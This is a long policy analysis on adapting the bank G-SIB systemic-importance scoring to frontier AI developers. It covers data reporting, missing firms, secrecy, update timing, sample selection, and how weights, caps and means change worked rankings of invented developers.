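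Developers also divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same passage might come to 200,000 tokens for one model and 250,000 for another. The second developer would appear 25% busier for the same work. A scorer could have every developer process the same sample of text, then use the results to convert token counts to a common unit, much like the Basel exchange rates. Images, audio and video would need their own conversion rates.

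Counting agents has further problems, even if everyone agrees on what one agent is. Suppose two developers each start 720,000 agents in a 30-day month, and each agent runs for an hour. One developer might report 720,000 agents and the other 1,000, the average number running at any moment. They could also differ on whether to include agents waiting for human approval. Customers also build agents with their own software, in which case the developer may see only a stream of requests.

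Written instructions could settle most of these questions, and for many of them, having every developer follow the same rule matters more than which rule is chosen. The choice does matter for internal use, because it changes what the indicator measures. Including internal use would help identify a laboratory like Alder, whose models have few outside users, but excluding it would better measure how much customers depend on the developer.

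Agreeing on definitions could take years, as Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, points out in a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of which incidents companies had to report was still not settled.

### What developers report now

In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission's AI Office of models with systemic risk and submit documents through a platform called EU SEND, which the Commission says keeps them confidential. They must also evaluate these models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under these rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

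The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests that month. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

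The requests were probably sent on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday. Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the AI Act, companies may decline to answer a simple request, but a developer would be unwise to rely on the title and assume the same applies here. Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring one or answering it misleadingly. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had also said that such requests would become mandatory in August.

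Before the AI Office had these powers, it struggled to get information. An official said in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Outsiders can't yet judge how much the formal requests have helped. A Commission spokesman said the rules had already forced developers to hand over information but declined to give details (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The office has about 125 staff, and not all of them work on safety.

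California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Frontier developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years. The risk summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

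New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks. Illinois has similar legislation. If auditors also checked usage figures, its yearly audits could become the nearest equivalent to a bank supervisor's validation.

Regulators can't simply combine these reports. Khan points out that the state laws, the EU's code of practice and American developers' voluntary commitments use different definitions and reporting formats.

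### Which indicators these reports would fill

A scorer with access to every confidential report would still have large gaps.

| Candidate indicator | What present reports would supply |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Figures for individual models, from EU documentation |
| Computing power the developer controls | No regular figure |
| Tokens processed, at home and abroad | No regular figure |
| Firms that use the models for important work | Some European financial firms, from their DORA registers |
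| Excess downtime of critical customers | No regular figure |
| Agents' permissions and the time between human checks | Descriptions in some risk assessments, but no common count |
| Dangerous capability | Test results, from tests that differ between developers |

Current reports are most useful for measuring training compute, which lawmakers already use as a standalone measure, and least useful for measuring how much customers depend on a developer. They focus on individual models and incidents because lawmakers designed them to manage safety risks. To score whole companies, a regulator would need a form that covers all of a developer's models and subsidiaries.

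The AI Office might be able to request some of the missing figures. But each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and Mondaq describes the power as a way to check that developers are meeting their existing duties. A request for the number of business users would be relatively easy to justify, since the Commission considers that number when it designates a model. A request for monthly token counts solely to rank companies would be harder to justify.

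Internal models are another likely gap. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament argue the EU's rules don't apply during research, testing and development. The Commission disagrees and says it can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even if the Commission is right, that power wouldn't produce yearly figures on how a developer uses agents internally.

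### What one missing firm does to the others

A relative score depends on everyone's data. If a firm doesn't report and the scorer leaves it out of the sample total, every other firm's share of that indicator rises:

new share = old share ÷ (1 − the missing firm's share)

If the missing firm has 25% of the activity, a developer's measured share rises from 12% to 16%. The developer could cross a 15% cutoff without changing anything about its business.

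When a firm is missing, the other firms' scores on any single indicator all rise by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Their order on a composite score can change, because the missing firm may be much larger on one indicator than on another. Suppose a missing developer has 10% of the sample's computing power and 50% of its tokens. The table shows the scores of two other developers, with the two indicators weighted equally.

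| | Computing power | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, everyone reports | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Second developer, everyone reports | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| First developer, one firm missing | 2,222 | 2,000 | 2,111 |
| Second developer, one firm missing | 1,333 | 3,200 | 2,267 |

The second developer moves ahead of the first only because someone else failed to report.

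A relative score for the world's AI developers would need China's participation. Chinese banks are in the Basel sample, and their supervisors take part in the same process as other countries' supervisors. No international body has a similar arrangement with Chinese AI developers. An American or European regulator could demand data from those that do business in its market, but would struggle to verify how much people use their models inside China. Mehta suggests that agreement between the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules. That could be enough for common safety standards, but a global score would still require China to take part.

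A scorer could estimate a missing firm's figures, as bank supervisors do. Suppose the other developers report a total of 750 units of activity, and the missing one has between 150 and 400. A developer with 120 units would then score 1,333 at the low estimate and 1,043 at the high one. Mehta's idea of assuming the worst about undisclosed figures would therefore lower the scores of all the absent firm's rivals. The scorer could avoid this by using the high estimate for the absent firm's own score and a middle estimate for the total.

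### Secrecy, abuse and outside checks

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these figures private. Token counts would show rivals how fast a business is growing, and a list of hospitals that can't manage without a particular model would help attackers choose targets. Publishing only the totals wouldn't fully protect developers, because so few would report. If three developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the sum of the other two. Banks don't have this problem because their individual figures are already public.

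Publishing the scores instead has a similar drawback, because anyone who knows a developer's share of an indicator and the total can multiply them to get the amount. If the scorer keeps the totals secret, developers can't do what banks can do now, which is work out in advance how a change in their business would affect their scores.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the instructions and a broad score band for each developer, and to give the exact figures only to the regulator and independent auditors. Researchers could then question the method, though they couldn't recompute a score. Publication would probably do less good than in banking because, as Mehta notes, a laboratory's business partners have no market in which to continually reprice its risk, as a bank's lenders do.

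Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to hide mistakes. Khan observes that under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write its own transparency report and decide what to redact, on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. The proposed yearly audit wouldn't check whether the report was complete. Khan proposes rules that specify what the report must contain and how often developers must file it, give someone the power to settle disputes over redactions, and require developers to file the full version with a regulator in confidence.

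Mehta adds ways to check the numbers. Developers would publish both their own estimate of a model's potential for harm and one calculated under standard rules, so that any gap would be visible. Outside auditors could examine how developers reached their figures, and developers would face penalties for material misreporting. An auditor could check token counts against customers' invoices and cloud companies' records. Free and internal use leave no invoices, so the auditor would also need access to the developer's logs.

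A regulator with all this information could also abuse it. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services or insert backdoors, or punish those that fall out of favour. Even a voluntary scheme carries this risk, because a later government could take over the reporting system and make it compulsory. He proposes these safeguards:

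- a law that limits what officials may do with the data, with penalties for other uses;
- a reporting form that leaves out model weights, user data and commercially sensitive internal details;
- an oversight board with seats for laboratories and civil society, and public reports on who has used the data;
- the right to challenge a designation in court;
- an expiry date, after which the legislature must renew the scheme.

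Collecting less data is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, since a hostile government can't misuse data it doesn't have. But it makes substitutability harder to measure, because that requires knowing which critical customers rely on which developer. The regulator could reduce the danger by having each sector's existing supervisor collect the customer data and pass on only a total for each developer. Health authorities, for example, could report the total excess downtime across hospitals for each developer without naming the hospitals.

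Mehta's reporting system is meant to produce the measurements that he concedes "do not yet exist". He accepts that a central regulator's ability to see dangers building up across laboratories is only a claim until trials demonstrate it. A trial could begin with a single indicator, such as token counts. Several developers would apply the same draft counting instructions to the same invented usage records, to show how much their answers differ.

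## Can a score relative to peers keep up with a fast-moving frontier?

A legislature that sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to change the law whenever that threshold no longer identifies the right developers. Bank regulators can keep the same cutoff of 130 basis points because they update the sample totals every year. As the totals grow, a bank needs more business to reach the cutoff.

An AI regulator could use relative scoring in the same way. If frontier developers' total computing power grew a hundredfold in a few years, a developer with a fifth of it would still score 2,000 basis points on that indicator. Efficiency gains that all developers share would cancel out too.

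The alternative is fixed-coefficient scoring, which multiplies each firm's absolute amounts by constants set in advance. The table below compares the two methods for an invented developer that starts with 2 of the 10 units of computing power in its sample. The fixed coefficient is 1,000 points per unit, so both scores start at 2,000.

| What happens | Relative score | Fixed-coefficient score |
|---|---|---|
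| Nothing | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Every developer grows tenfold | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Only this developer grows tenfold | 7,143 | 20,000 |
| Every other developer grows tenfold | 244 | 2,000 |

Relative scores always add up to 10,000 across the sample, so they measure each developer's share of total importance, not the total itself. If every developer grows tenfold, no score changes, even if their models can now do far more damage. A developer that stands still while its rivals grow tenfold loses almost nine-tenths of its score, although its models are as dangerous as before.

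### Two American methods side by side

An American bank's surcharge is the higher of the results from two methods. Method 1 is essentially the Basel method, which scores banks relative to their peers, and it decides which banks are G-SIBs. Those banks then calculate a second score under Method 2, which uses fixed coefficients.

Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, give the formula for most of the Method 2 coefficients:

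coefficient = 2 × 10,000 × the indicator's weight ÷ the average sample total for 2012 and 2013, in dollars

This is the relative formula with the totals held fixed and the result doubled. A bank with 2% of the old total for an indicator gets 400 points on it before weighting, instead of 200.

The Federal Reserve froze the totals to make scores predictable. Under Method 1, a bank can shrink and still see its score rise if its rivals shrink faster. Under Method 2, a bank's score depends only on its own business, so it can plan its capital more easily. The Federal Reserve knew in 2015 that economic growth would push Method 2 scores up, and it promised to review the coefficients periodically. According to Campbell and colleagues, it didn't review them until 2026.

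Method 1 and Method 2 scores moved roughly together until the end of 2019. Over the next five years, the combined Method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their combined Method 1 scores fell by 3%. The banks' balance sheets grew unusually fast after the pandemic began and the government and the central bank acted to support the economy. Method 1 scores hardly moved because the global totals have tended to grow about as fast as the American banks' figures.

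The two methods can produce very different requirements. JPMorgan Chase's American surcharge was double its Basel surcharge (Migliorato, 2025, *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*). A year later, the gap between American and Basel surcharges was the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

An 18% drift over five years is slow by AI standards. A quantity that triples every year grows by 18% in about eight weeks. Fixed coefficients for computing power or tokens would therefore need revising several times a year to stay as accurate as the American bank coefficients were after five years without an update.

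### The proposal of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comments on revising the surcharge, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The main change would divide most Method 2 coefficients by 1.2. The Federal Reserve based this number on the gap of about 20 percentage points that had opened between the two methods since 2019. A bank with 600 points from the affected indicators would have 500 from them after the change.

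After that, the Federal Reserve would index the coefficients to nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the economy's output at current prices. If the rule took effect in 2027, the adjustment in 2028 would be:

adjustment = average nominal GDP in 2025–2027 ÷ average nominal GDP in 2024–2026

Dividing the coefficients by this number keeps a bank's score steady if its business grows as fast as the economy. With an adjustment of 1.05, a bank that grew by 5% would keep its score, and one that didn't grow would lose nearly 5%. The Federal Reserve would leave the coefficients unchanged if average growth over three years was negative. Otherwise scores would rise in a long recession, when extra capital requirements could make the downturn worse.

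Among its smaller changes, the proposal would set Method 2 surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so a bank just above a boundary would no longer face a large jump. Banks would count derivatives in their cross-border business. The Federal Reserve would also cut the share of short-term wholesale funding in the combined scores from nearly 30% to about 20%.

Campbell and colleagues, whose note the Financial Services Forum published, estimate the effect on the average surcharge of the American G-SIBs:

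| Rule | Average surcharge |
|---|---|
| Present rule | 2.7% |
| The March proposal | 2.3% |
| Full adjustment for economic growth since 2012 | 1.7% |
| Method 1 alone | 1.4% |

The Forum represents the banks that would benefit, and its economists favour the full adjustment. They argue that a bank shouldn't face a higher surcharge just because it grew along with the economy. American nominal GDP has risen by 91% since the period used to set the coefficients, so they would divide the coefficients by 1.91 instead of 1.2.

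But another figure in their note weakens the case. They calculate that a bank with a constant share of the global total would have seen its Method 2 score for size rise by 29%. If the aim is to stop penalising banks that only keep their market share, the size coefficient should be divided by 1.29. Dividing it by 1.91 would reward a bank for belonging to an industry that grew more slowly than the American economy. That may be fair, but it requires the different argument that a bigger economy can absorb bigger failures.

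The Federal Reserve makes that argument when it calls systemic risk "inherently a relative concept". Yet it derived the factor of 1.2 by comparing Method 2 with Method 1 rather than with the economy. This treats Method 1 as the correct measure, although Method 1 can't measure growth that all large banks share. If the world's banks all became more dangerous after 2019, the correction would remove that increase along with the effects of inflation.

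Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects to the cut altogether. It cites June testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who called the choice of 2019 as a starting point "the compromise that we were able to strike". She said going back to 2015 would have lowered requirements further than some board members wanted. Better Markets argues that the number therefore lacks the analytical basis the law requires.

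Better Markets also thinks surcharges should rise. It wants the Federal Reserve to reconsider its choice of reference bank because the American government used emergency powers in 2023 when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, though neither was a G-SIB. If the failure of a bank that size is already too damaging, the reference bank should be smaller, and the expected-impact formula would then give every G-SIB a higher surcharge.

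Better Markets would accept indexing only if it were capped at 2% a year. Without the cap, it argues, indexing would lower surcharges in booms, when risks build up. Section 616 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, directs regulators to aim for capital requirements that rise in expansions and fall in contractions. If the index rises by 6% in a boom while a bank's business grows by 4%, the bank's score falls by about 2% under the proposal but rises by about 2% with the cap. The three-year average reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

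The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on indexing to consumer prices instead of nominal GDP. Consumer prices usually rise more slowly, so the score of a bank that grew with the economy would still gradually increase.

The rule was not final on 1 December 2026. Bowman told Congress that day that she expected to complete the surcharge framework and a wider set of capital rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She expected a vote on the wider rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026). Large banks had lobbied for a bigger reduction, but their executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman, accusing her of meeting secretly with bank executives about the rules. In November,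 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending, according to Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026).

### Two years against seven weeks

Updating the totals every year helps a relative score keep up only if the obligations follow quickly. In banking they take effect two years after the date of the data, which is why BNP Paribas's higher requirement does not apply until January 2028. The American rules have the same gap, so an increase based on end-2026 data would take effect on 1 January 2029.

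On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one number, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 15 times between the date of the data and the date a bank-style requirement took effect.

A new developer could go even longer without new obligations. If a company launched a leading model in March 2026 and thousands of businesses adopted it within weeks, the banks' timetable would have the company first report figures for the end of 2026, appear on the list in November 2027 and face its new obligations in January 2029, 34 months after the launch.

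Some indicators change more slowly. The lead on a capability index can pass to a rival overnight, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model will probably still use it next year. Yearly data might be enough to track how long customers would take to switch, while capability and agents' permissions need more frequent checks. The delay is tolerable in bank scoring partly because the list of systemically important banks changes so little.

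The Federal Reserve delays surcharge increases to give banks time to raise capital, or to shrink and avoid the higher surcharge. If a bank's score falls back the following year, the lower score counts.

For AI developers, much of this should be reversed. A developer may need a year to build more secure data centres, but it can restrict access to a model or add human checks within days. If its score rises because its newest model is much more capable, waiting two years would leave that model without the extra precautions for most of its useful life. A regulator could require the quick measures at once, allow time for the slow ones, and lift obligations only after the score has stayed low for a while.

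Quarterly scoring would remove most of the delay. American banks already file the systemic risk report every quarter, although the surcharge depends on a yearly calculation. If an AI regulator collected figures every quarter and applied the results a quarter later, a new developer would wait at most about six months instead of 34.

Frequent scores are also noisier. A developer near the cutoff might cross it, drop below it and cross it again within a year. Averaging over a year would smooth this out but bring back part of the delay. If a developer's share of tokens over four quarters is 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, its average is under 19%, less than half its current share. A better rule would add a developer to the list after one quarter above the cutoff and remove it only after four quarters below.

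### Who belongs in the sample

Since a relative score depends on the other firms in the sample, the rule for choosing them matters as much as the formula. Most banks enter the Basel sample on size alone. A similar rule that selected AI developers by training compute could exclude Cedar, whose distilled model took little compute but has thousands of business customers. The composite score couldn't correct the mistake, because nobody would calculate it for a company outside the sample.

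A safer rule would include any developer that ranks in the top 20 for computing power, tokens processed, or performance on capability tests. The regulator should also be able to add a company that meets none of these conditions, as bank supervisors can.

Each new developer lowers the scores of the others. If a newcomer accounts for 20% of the enlarged total for every indicator, every other developer's score falls by 20%. A developer with 600 points would drop to 480, below a cutoff of 500, even though its models and customers haven't changed.

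The problem is worse if many companies reach the frontier. Five equal developers score 2,000 each, but 50 equal developers score only 200 each, below a cutoff of 500. The lower scores are right for the risk of a service stopping, because customers of any one developer have 49 alternatives, but wrong for the risk of theft, because thieves have 50 targets instead of five. Lowering the cutoff as the sample grows would keep these developers on the list, but it would also bring back the periodic rewriting that relative scoring was supposed to avoid.

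### Measuring the whole sector

A regulator could use a separate industry-wide measure to track the growth that relative scores miss. Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index, which would track how fast the combined damage estimates (ECAR) for frontier models at systemically important laboratories are rising. It would also use two faster inputs: whether models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds declared in advance, and how quickly scores on standard tests of AI agents are improving. When the index rises, all these laboratories would face tighter controls, even if their ranking stayed the same.

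Mehta models his proposal on the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares lending in an economy with its long-run trend. Bank regulators use the gap to help decide when all banks should hold more capital. It doesn't bind them, but they have to refer to it when they explain their decision publicly. Mehta wants the same arrangement for AI, partly because his index can't distinguish a genuine advance across the industry from a race between competitors or the spread of one good idea.

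A more serious flaw in the index is that Mehta measures two of ECAR's three factors, autonomy and reach, relative to the leading systems of the day. Suppose every model's compute, autonomy and reach double in absolute terms. On fixed scales the product would be eight times as large, but Mehta's total would only double, because autonomy and reach would be unchanged relative to the frontier. Part of his measure for the whole sector therefore misses growth shared by all models, as Method 1 does. The tests of agents might reveal some of that growth, but fixed scales would be simpler.

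The index also measures growth rather than level. If the industry's total rises from 10 to 100 in one year and then stays there, the index surges and falls back to zero. Controls would then relax even though the models were still ten times as dangerous as before. Mehta sees an advantage in relaxing controls during calm periods, since rules that visibly loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. That is plausible for temporary restrictions meant to slow a race. Permanent restrictions should depend on how much damage the models can do, so they should stay in place when progress stops.

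### Immediate reviews and a fixed floor

Even quarterly scoring is too slow for some changes. Mehta therefore combines a trailing measure, calculated over weeks to a few quarters, with events that lead the regulator to tighten controls immediately, such as a model crossing a threshold declared in advance on a test of dangerous capability. Mehta would also recalculate a model's potential damage whenever a developer connects it to more systems or users.

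For a ranking of companies, such an event could trigger an immediate review, with temporary restrictions until the regulator decides. This would give developers more certainty than the improvised order that shut down Fable 5. But Mehta warns that milestones can lead laboratories to hide their progress or to race to cross them before stricter rules apply. Tests by outsiders every quarter and before each major release would make progress harder to hide, because the developer couldn't choose when to test.

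The remaining gap is that a developer's relative score can fall just because its rivals grow. A fixed floor would close this gap by ensuring that any developer above a set absolute level stays on the list, whatever its rank. The American bank rules work in a similar way, since a smaller market share doesn't by itself lower a bank's Method 2 result. However, Method 2 sets a surcharge only for banks that Method 1 has already identified as G-SIBs. An AI floor would have to apply regardless of the relative score, or it would never cover a developer whose relative score is low.

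The floor would need occasional revision, which can be contentious, as the dispute over the bank coefficients shows. The argument that a larger economy can absorb larger losses also applies when an AI service stops. If 1,000 businesses lose access to a model, that matters less once the total number of businesses in the economy has doubled, so a regulator could reasonably index that part of the floor to economic growth. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when GDP rises. For dangerous capabilities, the regulator should raise the floor only on evidence that defences have improved, such as faster vaccine production or better screening of DNA orders.

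## How far do weights and aggregation decide the ranking?

A regulator with a sound sample and reliable data still has to combine the categories into one score, and the choice of formula can change the developers' ranking.

The four developers in the table below are invented and make up the whole sample. The table gives each developer's percentage share of the sample total for the AI versions of the five bank categories.

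| | Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Cross-border activity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 34 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 36 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 15 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 16 |

With equal weights, B comes first, followed by A, D and C. B ranks high mainly because its customers would struggle to replace it. C has few customers, but its agents have broad permissions and run for long periods between human checks.

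### Why the bank categories have equal weights

Three of the bank categories (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) match those in a report that international financial bodies gave the G20 in October 2009. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision added a category for complexity and, because its requirements would apply internationally, one for cross-border activity.

The Basel Committee gave each category a 20% weight to avoid favouring any one aspect of systemic risk, according to *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring* (Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2016), a paper by three finance professors at French universities. They agree that regulators with no economic reason to favour one category should weight them all equally.

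Even with equal weighting, the regulator affects each category's weight by choosing how many categories to use. If the Committee had kept only the first three of its five categories, size would count for a third of the score instead of a fifth. An AI regulator that split size into two categories, one for computing power and one for usage, would also raise size's weight to a third, because size would then make up two of the six categories.

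### Equal weights, unequal influence

In a sample of four developers, the average share in every category is 25%, so a category affects the ranking only if the developers' shares differ. If each developer had 25% of the total in the size category, that category would add five points to every score and leave the order unchanged.

The standard deviation measures how far the shares typically lie from their average. In the example it is 21.5 points for substitutability and 12.7 for interconnectedness. B leads A by two points overall because substitutability puts B seven points ahead, while the other four categories together put A five points ahead. A would come first if the weight of substitutability fell from 20% to below about 15% and the other categories shared the rest equally.

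A category's influence also depends on whether the developers that score high in it score high in the others. In this sample, complexity varies more than interconnectedness but adds little to the spread of the overall scores. C has the highest complexity score and the lowest overall score, so including complexity mostly narrows the gap between C and the leaders.

Bank data show the same uneven variation. Benoit and colleagues calculated that at the end of 2014, the standard deviation of banks' shares was 283 basis points for assets under custody and 91 for securities outstanding. Some banks held more than 15% of the sample's custody assets, while the average bank held little more than 1%.

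### The proposed correction

The published version of their research, *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (Benoit, Hurlin and Perignon, 2019), uses data for 119 American and international banks. It concludes that the official method "severely distorts the allocation of regulatory capital among banks". The proposed remedy is to divide each category score by that category's standard deviation before averaging:

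standardised score = average of (category score ÷ standard deviation of the category)

A bank's score then depends on how unusual the bank is in each category, relative to what is normal for that category. Researchers in education and psychology have long combined test results in a similar way.

The 2016 paper, an earlier draft with 106 banks from 20 countries, gives detailed results. Benoit and colleagues first reproduced the official G-SIB list of November 2015 exactly. Standardised scores then picked out the same 30 banks but sorted them differently into buckets. Some of the resulting changes in required capital were large:

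| Bank | Change in required capital (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | +8.4 |
| Bank of America | +5.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | −1.9 |
| HSBC | −5.0 |

Total extra capital for all G-SIBs rose only from €259 billion to €266 billion. These results partly reflect where the researchers drew the bucket boundaries. The official boundaries no longer applied because standardised scores have different units, so they drew new ones where they saw large gaps between banks.

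With data from a year earlier, the correction also added China Construction Bank to the list and removed Standard Chartered and State Street.

Standardising gives the four invented developers scores of 34.6 for B, 34.4 for A, 16.7 for D and 14.3 for C, rescaled to add up to 100. The order stays the same, but B's lead over A shrinks from 2 points to 0.2. Cutting the weight of substitutability to 14% and adjusting the other weights slightly would have the same effect.

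Whether standardising is an improvement depends on why substitutability varies so much. If a few firms dominate services that customers can't get elsewhere, the variation is useful information, and dividing by it hides part of the danger. Standardising makes more sense if the variation comes from how the regulator defined the indicators.

Standardising can also give odd results in a small sample. Suppose B's share of substitutability rises from 60% to 80% and the other three shares shrink in proportion. The standard deviation rises from 21.5 to 32, so B's standardised result for the category falls from 2.8 to 2.5, even though B has become more dominant. After rescaling, B's overall score rises by only 0.8 points, compared with four points under plain equal weights. A regulator would have to take this seriously because there are so few frontier developers.

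### Scores that move with exchange rates

The Basel method converts every bank's figures to euros, so when the dollar rises against the euro, American banks' shares of the totals rise even if their business hasn't changed. In a letter to the Committee, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) reported that JPMorgan Chase had significantly reduced its indicators in dollars between 2014 and 2015, but that the stronger dollar cancelled out the whole reduction.

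The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision originally planned to keep the sample totals fixed for three years, which would have given banks an absolute target. It dropped the plan in 2013, partly because it couldn't adequately correct for exchange-rate movements. Benoit and colleagues suggested using the same exchange rates from year to year and updating them only periodically. Exchange-rate movements would also affect an AI score based on revenue or spending, but not one based on tokens and computing power.

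### The cap on substitutability

In 2013, after three years of data, the Committee responded to the influence of substitutability by capping the category's score at 500 basis points, or 5% of the sample total. It left the category's weight at 20%.

In the end-2014 data, the cap affected four banks: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. Benoit and colleagues recalculated their scores without it and found that JPMorgan Chase would have had 629 points, enough for the top bucket. The cap put it one bucket lower and saved it €12.1 billion of capital. Citigroup also dropped a bucket and saved €5 billion. The other two banks stayed in the same buckets. With data from a year earlier, the cap lowered JPMorgan Chase by two buckets and saved it €20.1 billion, almost 17% of its core capital.

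The level of the cap and the number of categories it covers are matters of judgment. As a test, the researchers capped the 20 highest values in all five categories. This moved banks between buckets 30 times and cut required capital by nearly €140 billion, more than half the total for all G-SIBs.

A cap also weakens a bank's incentive to become less systemically important. If a category is capped at 5%, a bank with a 17% share gets the same category score whether it shrinks to 10% or grows to 20%. Benoit and colleagues add that once regulators cap one category, banks with high scores in another have good reason to lobby for a cap there too.

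In 2017 the Committee considered removing the cap. Benoit and colleagues welcomed the idea but warned that without standardising, substitutability would again have too much influence. Some large custody banks might then close part of their repo business (short-term lending against securities) to lower their scores. That would leave fewer banks in the market, each more important than before. The Committee kept the cap when it revised the method in 2018, and the cap is still in force.

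In the invented sample, capping substitutability at 40% cuts B's score from 36 to 32, so A ranks first with 34. The cap implies that B's share above 40% adds nothing to the damage its failure would do. This is hard to defend for an AI developer, because rivals may have no spare computing capacity for the customers above that level. B could also grow from 60% to 90% of the category without changing its own score.

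### Can one strength offset another?

In an ordinary average, a high share in one category makes up for a low share in another, point for point. C is 40 points ahead of D on complexity, but D's 20-point leads on interconnectedness and cross-border activity cancel this out, and its small leads in the other two categories put it ahead overall.

Weights determine how many points in one category offset a point in another. Doubling the weight of complexity assumes that one point of complexity does as much damage as two points in any other category. C's score then rises to 19.2 and D's falls to 14.2, so they swap places. A smaller increase is enough, since C overtakes D once the weight of complexity passes about 24%, with the other categories sharing the rest equally.

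A geometric mean makes it harder for one strength to offset weaknesses elsewhere. It multiplies the five shares and takes the fifth root:

geometric mean = (size × interconnectedness × substitutability × complexity × cross-border activity)^(1/5)

C's score falls from 14 to about 8.9 because its four low shares pull it down. A developer with a zero in any category would score zero overall.

The United Nations Development Programme has used a geometric mean for its Human Development Index since 2010, so that high incomes can't fully make up for poor health. That makes sense when the aim is a balanced result, but a developer can do great harm without being dangerous in every way. Having few foreign users, for example, would not make C's agents any safer.

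A quadratic mean would be easier to justify for a ranking of potential damage. It squares the shares, averages them and takes the square root, so a developer's highest shares count for more. C then scores 21 and D scores 17.9, which puts C third without any change to the weights. This rule assumes that damage rises faster than a developer's share, which may be true of only some harms.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Order |
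|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 34.0 | 36.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | B, A, D, C |
| Standardised categories | 34.4 | 34.6 | 14.3 | 16.7 | B, A, D, C |
| Substitutability capped at 40% | 34.0 | 32.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | A, B, D, C |
| Complexity with double weight | 31.7 | 35.0 | 19.2 | 14.2 | B, A, C, D |
| Geometric mean | 32.0 | 33.9 | 8.9 | 13.6 | B, A, D, C |
| Quadratic mean | 35.9 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 17.9 | B, A, C, D |

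The choices also interact. If a regulator capped substitutability at 40% and doubled the weight of complexity, A and B would tie at 31.7.

### Wall Street's dispute over short-term funding

Firms can work out what each formula would cost them, and they lobby accordingly. In 2026 four of the largest American banks disagreed about how the Federal Reserve should count short-term wholesale funding in its second scoring method. The result matters because, according to Walker, six American banks face higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under the Basel rules.

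The present formula is:

funding score = 350 × weighted short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a large bank has $600 billion of this funding and $1,800 billion of risk-weighted assets, while a smaller one has $300 billion and $600 billion. The large bank scores 117 and the smaller one 175, because the funding is divided by risk-weighted assets. The March proposal would drop that division, so the large bank would score twice as high as the smaller one.

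JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to the funding change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it, according to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026). The first two have plenty of deposits, and the other two rely more on wholesale funding. The proposal as a whole would lower capital requirements. But JPMorgan Chase told the Federal Reserve in June that the funding change would reduce its relief by $13 billion and Bank of America's by $9 billion, as Schroeder reported in *Les banques de Wall Street s'affrontent*. JPMorgan Chase estimated that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would each gain between $1 billion and $2 billion.

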